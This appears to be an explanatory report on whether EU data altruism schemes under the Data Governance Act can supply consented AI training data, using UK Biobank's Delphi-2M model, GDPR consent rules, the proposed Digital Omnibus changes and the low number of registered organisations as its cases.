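# Data altruism schemes as a basis for consented AI training data

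## What are data altruism and a consented training corpus?

Data altruism is the voluntary sharing of data for purposes of general interest, such as medical research or better public services, with no reward beyond compensation for the costs of sharing. The European Union created a legal framework for it in 2022 with the Data Governance Act (DGA). The legal definition, given on the Spanish government's *Data Altruism Organisations* page, covers both people who consent to the use of their personal data and holders of non-personal data, such as companies, who permit its use.

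Data altruism matters to artificial intelligence because developers train models on large amounts of data, and often gather data about people from the web without telling them. The data used to train a model is its training corpus. A corpus is consented if all its data subjects, the people the data describe, agreed to its use for training. A copyright licence alone is not enough, since a publisher can license a newspaper archive without asking the people who appear in it.

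### From donor to trained model

UK Biobank, a British store of health data and samples for research, recruited about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010. According to its *Participant information leaflet*, a volunteer would spend two to three hours at an assessment centre, answer questions and give samples of blood, saliva and urine. On the *Consent Form* (2006), volunteers also gave access to their medical records, for long-term use for "health-related research purposes", even after their incapacity or death. They accepted that they would not benefit financially, and they could leave at any time without giving a reason. The form does not mention AI.

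UK Biobank is the steward, meaning it keeps the data and decides who may use them. It gives access to approved researchers from universities, charities, governments and companies. It also kept adding records from general practices, hospitals and the cancer and death registers to each donor's file, so a person who consented in 2008 was still supplying data in 2020.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, used these files to train Delphi-2M, an AI model that forecasts a person's future illnesses from past ones. Their training corpus contained the histories of 402,799 participants, and they held back another 100,639 to check the model. Each history listed the person's diagnosis codes with the age at which each first appeared, plus sex, body mass, smoking, drinking and any death.

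During training, the model takes a history up to some point and outputs a rate λ for every possible next event. The probability that disease *j* comes next is λ<sub>j</sub> divided by the sum of all the rates. The training error is minus the logarithm of that probability, plus a similar term for the timing. An optimising program adjusts the model's 2.2 million parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this 200,000 times on small batches of histories. The trained model is a file of 2.2 million numbers and contains no table of patients.

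That file can be sent to places where the records cannot. The team took the parameters to Denmark and tested them, without retraining, on the histories of 1.93 million Danes. Accuracy fell slightly, from 0.69 in the comparable British test to 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The Danes had not volunteered. Their histories came from national registries that cover the whole population, and Danish law on ethics review does not apply to secondary analysis of this kind. The study therefore used data from both volunteers and people whose consent was not required.

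A trained model may carry traces of its training data, and data stewards differ on how much this matters. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* requires developers to return the parameters to UK Biobank and allows them to share the trained model with others, unless it could reproduce participants' records or generate equivalent ones, real or synthetic. UK LLC, which holds data from long-running British population studies, lets no trained model leave its secure system because participants' details may be embedded in the parameters.

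Delphi-2M shows why it is hard to draw a line around a consented training corpus. The model can generate invented life histories, and Shmatko and colleagues trained a second model only on 400,000 of these. The second model scored 0.74, against about 0.76 for the original. It was not trained directly on any donor's record, but it could not have been built without the donors' data.

### Consent under the GDPR

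The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, governs all use of personal data, including donated data. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person may withdraw it at any time. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains how these conditions apply to research in its consultation draft, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026).

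Consent is freely given when the person could refuse without suffering for it. The EDPB advises researchers not to rely on consent if they doubt that people could do so, as they might with prisoners, school pupils or unemployed people. A hospital also may not make treatment conditional on agreement to unrelated research. Payment for wages lost while taking part normally leaves consent free, but payment that forms a significant part of someone's income may not. Data altruism mostly avoids this problem because donors are reimbursed for their costs at most.

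Specific consent is given for a stated purpose, and informed consent requires the person to understand that purpose and know who is asking. Unambiguous consent requires a statement or a clear action. Silence does not count, so GDPR consent is an opt-in system that covers only the data of people who agree. An opt-out system, which uses everyone's data except that of people who refuse, can be lawful on other grounds but does not obtain consent.

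The GDPR gives stronger protection to health data, genetic data and other sensitive data, such as political opinions, by prohibiting their use unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, in which the person expressly states their agreement, for instance by signing. Some other exceptions are based on national or EU research laws and don't require consent.

The requirement that consent be specific causes the most trouble for research, since a biobank could not know in 2006 what scientists would want to study in 2026. The usual answer is broad consent, in which a person agrees once to a range of future research uses under stated oversight. The EDPB accepts broad consent for a field such as cancer research but considers "scientific research" in general too vague. Researchers must also make up for the missing detail with safeguards such as an independent review body, published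 information on each new project or a time limit.

In one of the EDPB's examples, patients at a network of university hospitals agree to research in a list of named medical disciplines. An ethics committee approves each project. After five years, the hospitals stop adding new treatment data unless the patient agrees again. They also ask patients again whenever they want to add a discipline.

Dynamic consent lets participants review and change their choices over time, usually online. In the EDPB's version, researchers ask for consent again for each project, or stage of a project, as its purpose becomes known. They can combine this with broad consent, which they get at the start, and ask again when a project falls outside what donors would reasonably expect. Dynamic consent suits studies that stay in close touch with their participants. However, people who are uncomfortable online may drop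 out, and the EDPB asks researchers to make sure that consent tools do not leave some groups under-represented.

### Three separate permissions

Consent under data protection law is separate from a copyright licence and from research ethics approval, though the three are easily confused. A developer who has one may still need the others.

A copyright waiver settles who may copy a voice recording, but not what anyone may do with the personal information in it. Mozilla's Common Voice project collects recordings of people reading sentences aloud. *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) offers 88 gigabytes of these recordings in English for training speech recognition, under a waiver that gives up copyright altogether. Mozilla still forbids users to try to identify the speakers.

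To give ethics approval, a committee judges whether a study treats its participants properly, and it often requires their informed consent to take part. This consent protects human dignity and bodily integrity, and the EDPB distinguishes it from consent to the use of personal data, even when both appear on the same form. UK Biobank (2025), for example, asks for consent from the "study partners" who report on a participant's symptoms and daily life, but its legal ground for using their answers is legitimate interest, which permits the use of personal data without consent when the person's rights do not outweigh the user's interest. UK Biobank does not rely on GDPR consent to use participants' own data either, though it promises to act within the consent they gave and to let them withdraw. The Medical Research Council (MRC), a British public funder, also separates the two kinds of consent in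 its guidance, *GDPR* (2021).

The donors whose data trained Delphi-2M agreed to take part in research, but the law that governs their data does not rely on that agreement. Whether their data is a consented corpus depends on whether agreeing to health research in 2006 also meant agreeing to AI training.

### Who looks after the data

A recognised data altruism organisation is a non-profit that is listed in a public register under the DGA and may use the DGA's label. One of the earliest is DATALOG, a Barcelona association. Residents can use it to donate data for research on their cities, according to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal. The European Commission has since proposed to repeal the DGA and move parts of it into other law.

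A biobank collects samples and health records from volunteers, usually under broad consent, and gives approved researchers access to them. In a data trust, trustees manage data, or people's rights over data, under a duty to act for the beneficiaries. The "data trustee" that the EDPB lists among its safeguards is instead a neutral intermediary with no duty to take the donors' side.

### Can anyone consent to a model with unknown uses?

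All these arrangements assume that a person can meaningfully agree to AI training. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that in important respects nobody can. They start with what they call the scope problem. A voice actor might agree to record audiobook narration, and a speech model trained on the recordings could then produce the actor's voice delivering hate speech or endorsing a politician. No consent form could list every possible output, and even developers cannot predict them all. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that such consent may be neither specific nor informed in the GDPR's sense.

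Their temporality problem is that a donor's influence stays in the model's parameters after the donor has withdrawn, and passes into later versions of the model. They also describe an "autonomy trap", in which people who agree help to build systems that may later narrow their own choices. For example, a lender's model trained on customers' financial histories may deny some of them credit.

Other work supports parts of this. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper on models of brain data, describes developers pretraining on decades of public datasets, combined from studies with different purposes and protocols, so it is unclear how the original consent terms apply to the final model. The interviews in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) include people who knew their work was probably being used to train AI, had no say in it, and would have withdrawn it if they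 could. These interviews show that such people exist, but not how common they are. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) adds an older complaint, that people do not read privacy notices.

The scope argument is weaker for models with a clear purpose. GDPR consent has to be specific about purposes, and a purpose can be clear even when the outputs are endless. A person who donates speech to train a speech recogniser does not need to foresee every sentence it will transcribe. Delphi-2M can generate any number of life histories, but all of them are forecasts of disease. The objection holds where the purpose itself is open, as with a general chatbot or a voice generator that customers can use for anything. The actor's case lies between the two. Hate speech in the actor's voice breaks the terms of the agreement, so the actor's consent was clear enough, but it gives the actor little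 protection unless somebody can enforce those terms once the developer no longer controls the model.

Medical researchers also faced the problem of unknown future uses long before AI. They responded with broad consent, in which donors agree to a field of research and to a body that will judge later projects. But the GDPR's special rules for research cover only genuinely scientific work. A private company can meet that standard, but one training a general commercial product cannot assume that it does.

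Broad consent does not help with the temporality problem, because a committee that reviews new projects has no power over a model that already exists. Consent of any kind also leaves much of the autonomy trap unaddressed. A lender can use a model to reject an applicant whose history was never in the corpus, so refusing to donate data would not have helped the applicant. Imitating a particular person's voice is different, because it usually requires recordings of that person.

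The scope problem therefore matters for deciding how far old biobank consents extend, and whether trustees, who can judge a use when it arises, do better than a form signed years earlier. The temporality problem matters for deciding what a developer owes a donor who withdraws after training.

### Four tests

A scheme that supplies training data by consent has to pass four tests, one of which is that its data must be lawful to train on. This requires a valid legal basis under the GDPR and any copyright and ethics permissions that apply.

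The corpus must be large enough for the model being trained. Shmatko and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of records, and that the best model for UK Biobank's half a million people had around 2 million parameters. General-purpose language models are many thousands of times larger.

Donors must be able to withdraw their donation, with some real effect on the data and preferably on the model trained on it. This can conflict with their privacy, because a steward who has fully anonymised the records can no longer tell which one to delete.

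Finally, the corpus must represent the people the model will be used on. Volunteers differ from people who don't take part, and the resulting error is called participation bias. UK Biobank's participants are, on average, richer and better educated than the general population, and more often white British. Most joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and because they had to be alive to join, the corpus contains no deaths before recruitment. This gap affects Delphi-2M's mortality estimates.

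## Do the EU's data altruism rules allow donated data to train AI?

The EU's data altruism rules let developers train AI on donated data if the training serves an objective of general interest and, for personal data, the donors' consent covers it. The rules, in Chapter IV of the DGA (Articles 16 to 25), offer organisations an official label in return for certain duties, but the label does not authorise anyone to use personal data. Under Article 1(3), the DGA "does not create a legal basis for the processing of personal data", and data protection law prevails if the two conflict. The organisation and any developer it supplies with data must therefore each comply with the GDPR.

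### Joining the register

Under recital 46, an organisation can practise data altruism without registering. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which are not binding in themselves. A hospital foundation that collects donated scans could therefore share them under the GDPR without registering. If it registers, it may call itself a "data altruism organisation recognised in the Union" and display a common logo, with a QR code that links to the EU register.

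To register under Article 18, an organisation must carry out data altruism, have legal personality, exist to serve objectives of general interest and operate without profit. It must also be "legally independent from any entity that operates on a for-profit basis", so a for-profit AI company cannot register itself. It is less clear whether a non-profit foundation funded by such a company could register, because the condition concerns legal independence, not funding.

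The organisation must keep its data altruism functionally separate from its other work. For example, a patients' association that also sells training courses would need a distinct structure to handle donated records. The organisation must also follow a rulebook, which the Commission was supposed to write.

To apply, the organisation gives a national authority its statutes, its sources of income, the objectives it will promote and the kinds of data it intends to hold. If the organisation qualifies, the authority must register it within 12 weeks, and the registration is valid in every member state. The organisation must report later changes within 14 days. An organisation based outside the EU needs a legal representative in a member state where it offers its services.

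Article 16 also lets member states adopt national policies on data altruism, for instance to help people donate data that public bodies already hold about them. This could matter for training because a health service or transport authority often has fuller records about people than they have themselves.

### Duties to donors and authorities

Before anyone processes the data, a recognised organisation must tell donors clearly which objectives of general interest the data will serve and, if applicable, the specific purpose. If the processing will take place outside the EU, it must also name the country, so donors should learn, for example, if a developer plans to train a model in the United States. Under Article 21, the organisation may use the data only for the objectives the donor allowed, and it may not use misleading marketing to recruit donors. It must also provide tools for giving consent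 and for withdrawing it easily.

Article 20 is the most useful provision for tracing a training corpus. The organisation must record everyone it allowed to process the data, when they processed it, the purpose they declared and any fees they paid. Each year it sends the authority a report listing these users and describing their objectives, their technical means and how they protected privacy. If a company trained a model on donated data, the records would include its name and declared purpose. Article 20 does not require the organisation to publish the report, although the GDPR gives people a right to ask who has received their data.

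Enforcement against data altruism organisations is light. If the authority finds a breach, it notifies the organisation, which has 30 days to respond, and it can order the breach to stop. An organisation that still does not comply loses the label and its place on the register, and the authority must make the decision public. Authorities can fine, suspend or close data intermediation services, the commercial go-betweens that the DGA also regulates, but Chapter IV gives them no such powers over data altruism organisations. However, recital 55 says member states should set penalties for breaches of the DGA, and data protection authorities keep all their powers under the GDPR.

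Registration is optional, so an organisation that loses the label can keep operating without it. Losing the label also has no effect on models developers have already trained.

### When does a model serve the general interest?

No article in Chapter IV mentions AI, but Recital 45 describes the scheme's aim as "sufficiently-sized data pools" that enable "data analytics and machine learning". The legislators expected people to train models on donated data and did not forbid it.

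The DGA's definition of data altruism gives examples of objectives of general interest: healthcare, combating climate change, improving mobility, official statistics, public services, public policy making and "scientific research purposes in the general interest". The list follows the words "such as", so other objectives can qualify. The definition also refers to objectives "as provided for in national law, where applicable", so member states may differ on which objectives qualify. This could cause trouble for a developer who wants to pool donations from several countries, even though an organisation's registration is valid in all of them.

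Whether donated data can train a model under these rules depends on what people will use the model for. A model that finds tumours on scans serves healthcare, and one that predicts bus delays serves mobility. A model that helps an advertiser choose whom to target serves no objective on the list, and it is hard to think of another that would cover it.

Training a general-purpose model is harder to justify under the listed objectives. A developer could argue that it serves several of them at once, since doctors, teachers and public offices all use chatbots, but the organisation has to tell donors which objective their data will serve and then keep to it. It could not honestly promise that for a general chatbot, because customers also use it for much that has nothing to do with the general interest. The case would be much stronger for a chatbot built only to answer questions about public services.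 It might also be stronger for a speech recogniser for a language that commercial products neglect, if its purpose is to give speakers access to those services.

The DGA gives donors little control over a finished model. The limit in Article 21 applies to how the organisation uses the data, and Chapter IV contains no rule about what people make from the data. A developer could train a model to predict heart disease and later adapt it to price life insurance without using the donated records again. If the model's parameters contain personal data, the GDPR still applies to them. Otherwise, donors depend on the organisation's contract with the developer, such as UK Biobank's terms on sharing trained models.

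Recital 46 recommends, but does not require, a secure processing environment run by the organisation itself as a safeguard. Under Article 2's definition, the operator of such an environment can supervise downloads and exports as well as "the calculation of derivative data through computational algorithms", which fits model training well. An organisation that required developers to train inside its own environment could inspect a model before allowing its export.

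### Companies as recipients

A commercial developer may receive donated data, because the non-profit condition applies only to the organisation that looks after the data. The DGA defines a "data user" as someone with lawful access who may use the data "for commercial or non-commercial purposes". The organisation may also charge developers for access, since Article 20 requires it to record any fees and report its revenue from them. Donors may be compensated only for their costs.

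Under the Data Governance Act (DGA), a company can pay a data altruism organisation, train a diagnostic model on the donated data and sell the model to hospitals at a profit. The use must serve the general interest, which a profitable product can do. Donors who object to commercial use are protected only if the organisation's consent form lets them refuse it.

Data altruism organisations can act as marketplaces only to a limited extent. Article 15 exempts them from the rules for data intermediation services unless they aim to establish commercial relationships between an open-ended number of donors and data users. An organisation cannot lose this exemption just by charging a fee, since Article 20 provides for fees. It probably would lose the exemption if it helped donors make their own deals with developers, and those deals would hardly be altruism if donors earned money from them.

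The company must also have consent that covers its project. A donor can consent to a named commercial product, such as a particular model for detecting skin cancer. Unlike broad consent, this consent does not depend on whether the project counts as research.

### Consent to models nobody has planned

Under recital 46 of the Data Governance Act (DGA), holders of non-personal data may permit uses "not established at the moment of giving the permission". A wind farm operator could donate turbine readings today and let developers use them for any model that serves the general interest, including one first proposed in 2030. The act has no equivalent for personal data, for which the GDPR requires specific consent.

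The GDPR relaxes its requirement for specific consent a little for research. Recital 33 acknowledges that researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data, and it says people should be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" if the work follows recognised ethical standards. Recital 50 of the DGA repeats the point for data altruism. This broad consent has a modest legal footing because none of the GDPR's articles mentions it. The articles require consent to be specific, and recital 33 helps courts and authorities decide how specific.

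The EDPB's draft guidance allows broad consent for a named field of research but not for scientific research as a whole. The details could change, since in June 2026 the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) still described the EDPB's work on the subject as "on-going".

Under this approach, a donor can agree to models that do not exist yet if they fall within a field the donor has chosen. For example, a woman might agree in 2027 to research on heart disease, and in 2031 a university might want to train a model on her heart traces using a method invented after she signed. Her consent should cover this, provided an ethics committee approves the project and she can find information about it. It would not cover a model for detecting dementia from the same traces, or a general medical chatbot.

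A consent form that gave "AI training" as its only purpose would probably fail. Training is a technique that people use in every field, so donors would learn less about the purpose from that phrase than from "cancer research". A better form would name the field and state that researchers may train models, who may receive the trained models, and whether companies may sell them.

The organisation must inform donors "prior to any processing", which could require only a single notice at the time of donation or a notice of each new purpose before a developer starts work. The second, stricter reading would bring data altruism close to dynamic consent. The organisation has to state the specific purpose only "if applicable", which favours the first reading where donors have given broad consent. Notifying donors of each project would still be safer, because it is one of the EDPB's safeguards for broad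 consent.

In one respect, the DGA protects donors to a recognised organisation better than the GDPR alone would. The GDPR treats further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. A transport authority that collected travel records to plan bus routes might rely on this to let researchers use them to study depression. Under Article 21 of the DGA, a recognised organisation could do the same with donated travel records only if the donors had agreed to that objective.

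### The consent form and the rulebook

The DGA provided for two instruments to make the scheme work across borders. One was a European data altruism consent form, which Article 25 (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman) required the Commission to create. The form would collect consent "across Member States in a uniform format", with separate modules for different sectors and purposes. Donors could give and withdraw consent for a specific use of their data. The form had to be available on paper and in a machine-readable version.

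The machine-readable version would have been especially useful for AI. A developer combining donations from ten countries needs to know, for each record, whether the donor agreed to this kind of use and whether they have since withdrawn consent. If every organisation recorded consent in the same format, software could check this and leave out records that did not qualify. Without a common form, the developer has to compare ten sets of wording in several languages, and may find that some donors agreed to research but not to commercial products.

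Article 22 required the Commission to prepare the rulebook in close cooperation with data altruism organisations. The rulebook would have set out what organisations must tell donors before they consent, along with technical and security requirements for storing data and managing consent. It would also have recommended standards for making different organisations' data compatible and included plans for publicising the scheme. Organisations would have had 18 months to comply after the rulebook took effect.

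The Commission adopted the common logo in 2023 but completed neither the consent form nor the rulebook, for which Articles 22 and 25 of the DGA set no deadline. The rulebook condition for joining the register has therefore never applied, and each organisation writes its own consent form. The label shows that an organisation meets the conditions on its structure and purpose, but it does not show that the organisation follows a common EU standard for consent or security, although legislators intended it to.

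### What the Digital Omnibus would change

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend several digital laws and repeal the DGA. It would move the rules on data altruism into the Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data from connected products. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft that national governments discussed in June, has the new text in Articles 32a to 32g.

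| | DGA, in force | Council draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register | One per member state, plus an EU register | One EU register |
| Entry conditions | Non-profit, legally independent, functionally separate, follows the rulebook | The same, without the rulebook |
| Decision on an application | 12 weeks | 12 weeks, with one extension of up to 12 more |
| Registration fee | No provision in Chapter IV | Authorities may charge one |
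| Giving and withdrawing consent | EU form, plus tools for easy withdrawal | Electronic means, with no EU form |
| Records of who used the data | Detailed records and a yearly report | No equivalent |
| National policies | Optional | No provision |
| Penalty for continued breach | Loss of the label and removal from the register | The same |

The draft would keep much of the scheme, including the label and logo. Organisations would still have to tell donors the purpose of the processing and whether any of it would happen outside the EU, and use the data only for objectives that donors allowed. A single register would be easier for a developer to search than a set of national ones. Recital 8 says governments should be able to fund data altruism organisations that are legally separate from them, which could help because these organisations must be non-profit.

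The loss of the record-keeping duty would do the most harm to a consented training corpus. Article 20 of the DGA is the only provision in Chapter IV that requires an organisation to record who used the data and why. The May draft has no equivalent for data altruism organisations, although it does require recognised data intermediation services to keep a log. Authorities could still request information to check compliance, but an organisation might not have kept these records. The GDPR requires organisations to record the categories of recipients, but not their names. An organisation might therefore be unable to tell a donor years later which models had been trained on their data.

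The draft would also let authorities charge registration fees and reduce them for small companies and start-ups. It does not mention non-profits, though some might count as small enterprises and get the discount.

Repealing the DGA would also remove its definition of "data user", which expressly mentions commercial purposes. Czech negotiators asked to keep the definition for that reason, in comments that the Council of the EU circulated. Without it, companies could probably still receive donated data, since nothing in Articles 32a to 32g excludes them, but this would be less certain. The repeal would also remove Recital 45, which mentions machine learning. Recitals 7 and 8 of the draft, which explain the new rules on data altruism, do not mention machine learning.

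### Simplification and its critics

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would combine the EU's data laws, mainly to reduce complexity, because the laws overlap and their definitions do not match perfectly. The Commission argues that simpler rules would make data altruism more attractive. It describes the amendments as technical and says they would preserve the protection of fundamental rights.

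Recital 7 of the Council's draft calls the rulebook, the consent form and the "obligation on Member States to have national policies" unnecessary, in part because the EDPB is working on guidance about scientific research.

One weakness in this reasoning is that deleting Article 16 of the DGA would save governments almost nothing. The article allows member states to have a policy on data altruism but does not require one, and they must notify the Commission only if they have one.

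The EDPB's guidance is also a poor substitute for the consent form. It explains what valid consent requires but does not provide a common format that donors can sign or software can read. It covers research but not the other purposes for which people can donate data, such as transport planning, public services or official statistics. It also does not cover companies that donate non-personal data, although the form was meant to serve them too.

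The argument about the rulebook is stronger, because a small non-profit with no income from its donors may not be able to afford much compliance. However, the Commission could have published a short consent form without a rulebook. The Commission would then have done most of the work, and each organisation would not have had to draft its own form.

Other critics object to the Omnibus's data rules as a whole. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* argues that real simplification requires a fully redrafted data act. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, published in September 2026, finds that a few of the provisions simplify the law but that more of them would work against the Commission's own aims. A critic could make a similar case about the data altruism changes, since the scheme would have fewer rules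 but donors and developers would lose the tools that might have made it easier to use.

### From the May draft to the October agreement

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took longer over the data provisions than over most of the rest. Its presidency issued a first compromise on them on 15 April 2026, according to a Council progress report. By 22 June the Council had a draft negotiating mandate, with the recital on data altruism unchanged from the May version.

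The governments were due to agree at the end of June. Then Germany and seven other countries, including Italy, Poland and Sweden, asked for more time to assess the package, according to the Czech association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*.

The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026), presents the position as a way to streamline the rules on data, privacy and cyber reporting. The text runs to 179 pages, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). It is not yet law, and its provisions on data altruism may differ in detail from those of May.

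One part of the October agreement affects data altruism indirectly. The Commission had wanted to clarify when pseudonymised data, which has been stripped of names and other direct identifiers, stops being personal. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. A narrower definition could have let organisations treat more donated records as non-personal, and so permit uses the donors had never heard of. The Council also backed a rule that would let developers train AI on personal data without consent, on the ground of legitimate interest.

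The European Parliament has not settled its position on the Digital Omnibus proposal. Its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for it, according to the Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Their joint draft report, published in June, includes new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

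Members of the lead committees then tabled more than 1,800 amendments, according to *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026) by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ. Four political groups want to delete a neighbouring provision that would let public bodies set different licence terms for different users of their data, so Parliament may well reopen other parts of the data rules.

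Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the Council's text. Only then can it negotiate a final law with the Council and the Commission, so this package will miss the end-of-2026 date by which national leaders wanted a deal on all the EU's simplification packages. Until a new law applies, recognised organisations must still keep the records that Article 20 requires, and the Commission must still produce the consent form it wants to abolish.

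## How many organisations and people have used data altruism?

In May 2025, 20 months after the rules took effect, the EU register of recognised data altruism organisations listed only one, the Barcelona association DATALOG. It probably still listed one, or very few, in late 2026. There is no official count of donors, because the DGA requires organisations to report who has used the data but not how many people have given it.

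### One entry on the register

DATALOG registered on 5 February 2024, according to the Spanish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation's *National Public Register of Recognised Data Altruism Organisations*. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, said during its 2024–25 session that the EU register contained only one altruism organisation, in Spain. DATALOG was still the only entry in March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Registro de la UE de organizaciones reconocidas de gestión de datos*, a Spanish translation of the EU register. MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025) gave the same total in May.

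Later evidence is thinner. Spain's own register still had a single entry in December 2025, and Spain had not withdrawn recognition from any organisation. In July 2026 datos.gob.es called DATALOG one of the pioneers on the EU list, so the list may include others, but it named none.

Other countries have set up registration procedures. Portugal's application page, *Registo de Organismos de Altruísmo de Dados ROA*, dates from January 2026. Austria keeps a national register, according to *Data altruism organisations (DAOs)* on USP, the government's business portal. The Czech telecoms regulator, CTU, also keeps one, according to its page *Data altruism*. A second or third organisation could have registered through any of these by late 2026.

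### What DATALOG does

DATALOG began with support from Barcelona's Universitat Pompeu Fabra, among others. It wants researchers and public bodies to use its urban data to work on problems such as energy poverty, inequality and transport. People and organisations can donate data through MiDATALOG, a service that uses the association's own consent protocol.

According to datos.gob.es, DATALOG is working on three forms of access. A browser will show existing data, grouped and anonymised. Sandboxes, separate test environments, let researchers experiment with synthetic or anonymised data. A secure research environment gives access to the real data, which nobody can take off the server.

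A developer could in principle train a model inside the secure environment. DATALOG's terms would determine whether the finished model could leave, since a model's parameters can carry traces of the records it was trained on. Neither the Spanish register nor datos.gob.es gives a number of donors or mentions any model trained on DATALOG's data. Such a model could still exist, because DATALOG need not publish its yearly report on who used its data.

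DATALOG's register entry lists its purposes as scientific research, technological development and innovation, and the promotion of research. Almost any research model would fit these purposes, but donors' consent is valid only if they agreed to something narrower. A developer would therefore have to read the donor's consent to find out whether a particular donation could train a particular model.

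### The comparison with data intermediaries

The DGA also created a register for data intermediation services, which are commercial go-betweens. Some are marketplaces where companies sell datasets to each other, and others help individuals manage who can use their personal data.

Their numbers have grown, but far less than the Commission expected. There were 11 at the end of 2024 and 24 from six countries on 27 June 2025, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DGA in practice* (2025), a Dutch account of the first two years. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the Digital Omnibus, put the number at 27 in November 2025. The Commission's original impact assessment had forecast 100 to 150, so registrations had reached 18 to 27% of the forecast.

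Both parts of the DGA have therefore fallen short, probably for some of the same reasons. But 27 intermediaries have registered, compared with one altruism organisation. The most obvious difference is that registration is compulsory for intermediaries, so some of the 27 may have registered only because they had to. Altruism organisations register only if they think the label is worth having.

### Late national authorities

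An organisation cannot join the register until its country has an authority to apply to. The DGA required every member state to name one by 24 September 2023, and many did not. On 23 May 2024 the Commission opened infringement proceedings, the first step towards taking a government to court, against 18 of the 27 member states. In November 2025, six had still not notified the Commission of their authorities.

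Germany was among the 18. Its parliament first debated the necessary law on 17 October 2024, more than a year after the deadline, according to *The Data Governance Act*, an article by BvD, a German association of data protection officers. Of the states surveyed in Cullen International's *Competent authorities for EU data rules* (2026), only the Czech Republic and Slovakia had not designated all their authorities by September 2026.

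Delay clearly affected the registration of intermediaries. The Netherlands had none on the register at the end of 2024. Its competition and consumer regulator, the ACM, became responsible for the DGA on 19 November 2024 and approved the first Dutch intermediary in February 2025. By late June there were eight, a third of the EU total. More followed, including a foundation in Utrecht that the ACM registered under a 2026 case number.

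Delays in setting up national authorities explain much less about data altruism than about data intermediaries. ACM's *Data Governance Act* invited both altruism organisations and intermediaries to apply for their labels. Eight Dutch intermediaries were registering in the first half of 2025, but no Dutch altruism organisation had registered by May. France had seven of the first 11 intermediaries, so it had a working authority early on, but it had no altruism organisation either. Nine member states were not in the infringement proceedings, and after a further year they had produced one registration between them.

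*The Data Governance Act after one year*, published on the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, describes countries implementing the law at different speeds and public bodies still adapting their processes, staff skills and computer systems. Uneven progress is reasonable for a law that depends on 27 governments. A non-profit also needs time to find money and write consent forms after its country opens a register, so organisations in the slowest countries might only be ready to apply in 2026 or 2027. But if delay were the main obstacle, the countries that were ready first should have had several organisations by now, and they had only DATALOG in the spring of 2025.

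### Complexity, trust and money

In the Commission's mid-2025 public consultation on its data strategy, respondents named administrative or legal complexity as the biggest obstacle to altruistic data sharing, followed by low trust and financial sustainability. This is the most direct evidence the Commission offers on data altruism, but mostly organisations and specialists with an interest in the law answer such consultations. Their ranking is therefore better evidence of the difficulties they face than of why ordinary people have not donated data.

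Complexity comes mostly from the overlap with the GDPR and the lack of a common consent form. MLex reported that the Commission abandoned the rulebook because so few organisations had registered. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because not knowing what the rulebook would require may have been one reason organisations did not register.

The Commission's remedy, which changes the rules on intermediaries and altruism, could make the second obstacle worse. In a staff document, the Commission accepts that the changes could reduce oversight, make the market less transparent and lower users' trust, but it considers these effects limited because the market is still small. The market's size does limit the harm the changes could do today, but the market may be small partly because people do not trust it.

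Money is likely to be a more serious problem for altruism organisations than for intermediaries, because they must be non-profit and donors pay them nothing. The Commission has estimated what it costs to run an intermediary, and the figures give a rough idea of the scale:

| Fixed cost per year | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Core staff | €150,000 |
| Infrastructure and security | €40,000 |
| Set-up assets, spread over time | €20,000 |
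| Offices and internet | €15,000 |
| Software support | €15,000 |
| Training, travel and equipment | €10,000 |
| Total | €250,000 |

These are stylised averages, and an association run by volunteers or housed in a university could spend much less. But most of the costs stay the same however many people donate. At €250,000 a year, an organisation would spend €250 per donor with 1,000 donors and €2.50 with 100,000. The organisation can charge developers for access, but they will pay little for data from 1,000 people. A new organisation therefore needs a grant or a sponsor to get through its early years, and the DGA does not provide either.

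This fits the findings of a preprint summarised in MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus*, whose writer contributed to the preprint. According to the article, the main obstacle for both intermediaries and altruism organisations is a lack of structural support, particularly from member states and the Commission. Compulsory registration, which the Omnibus would abolish for intermediaries, was not a key obstacle. The article does not include how many organisations the researchers studied or how they chose them, so it is unclear how widely the finding applies. The finding is consistent with the view of the Dutch member of parliament, who said that regulating was only one side of the matter and stimulating was the other.

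EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the Commission has not identified why the existing instruments failed to attract users, or what prevents people and companies from sharing data. This criticism is largely fair for data altruism. The staff document examines in some detail how the rules burden intermediaries, for example by requiring them to set up a separate legal entity, but for altruism it gives only the consultation's ranking of obstacles.

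### A label that brings little benefit

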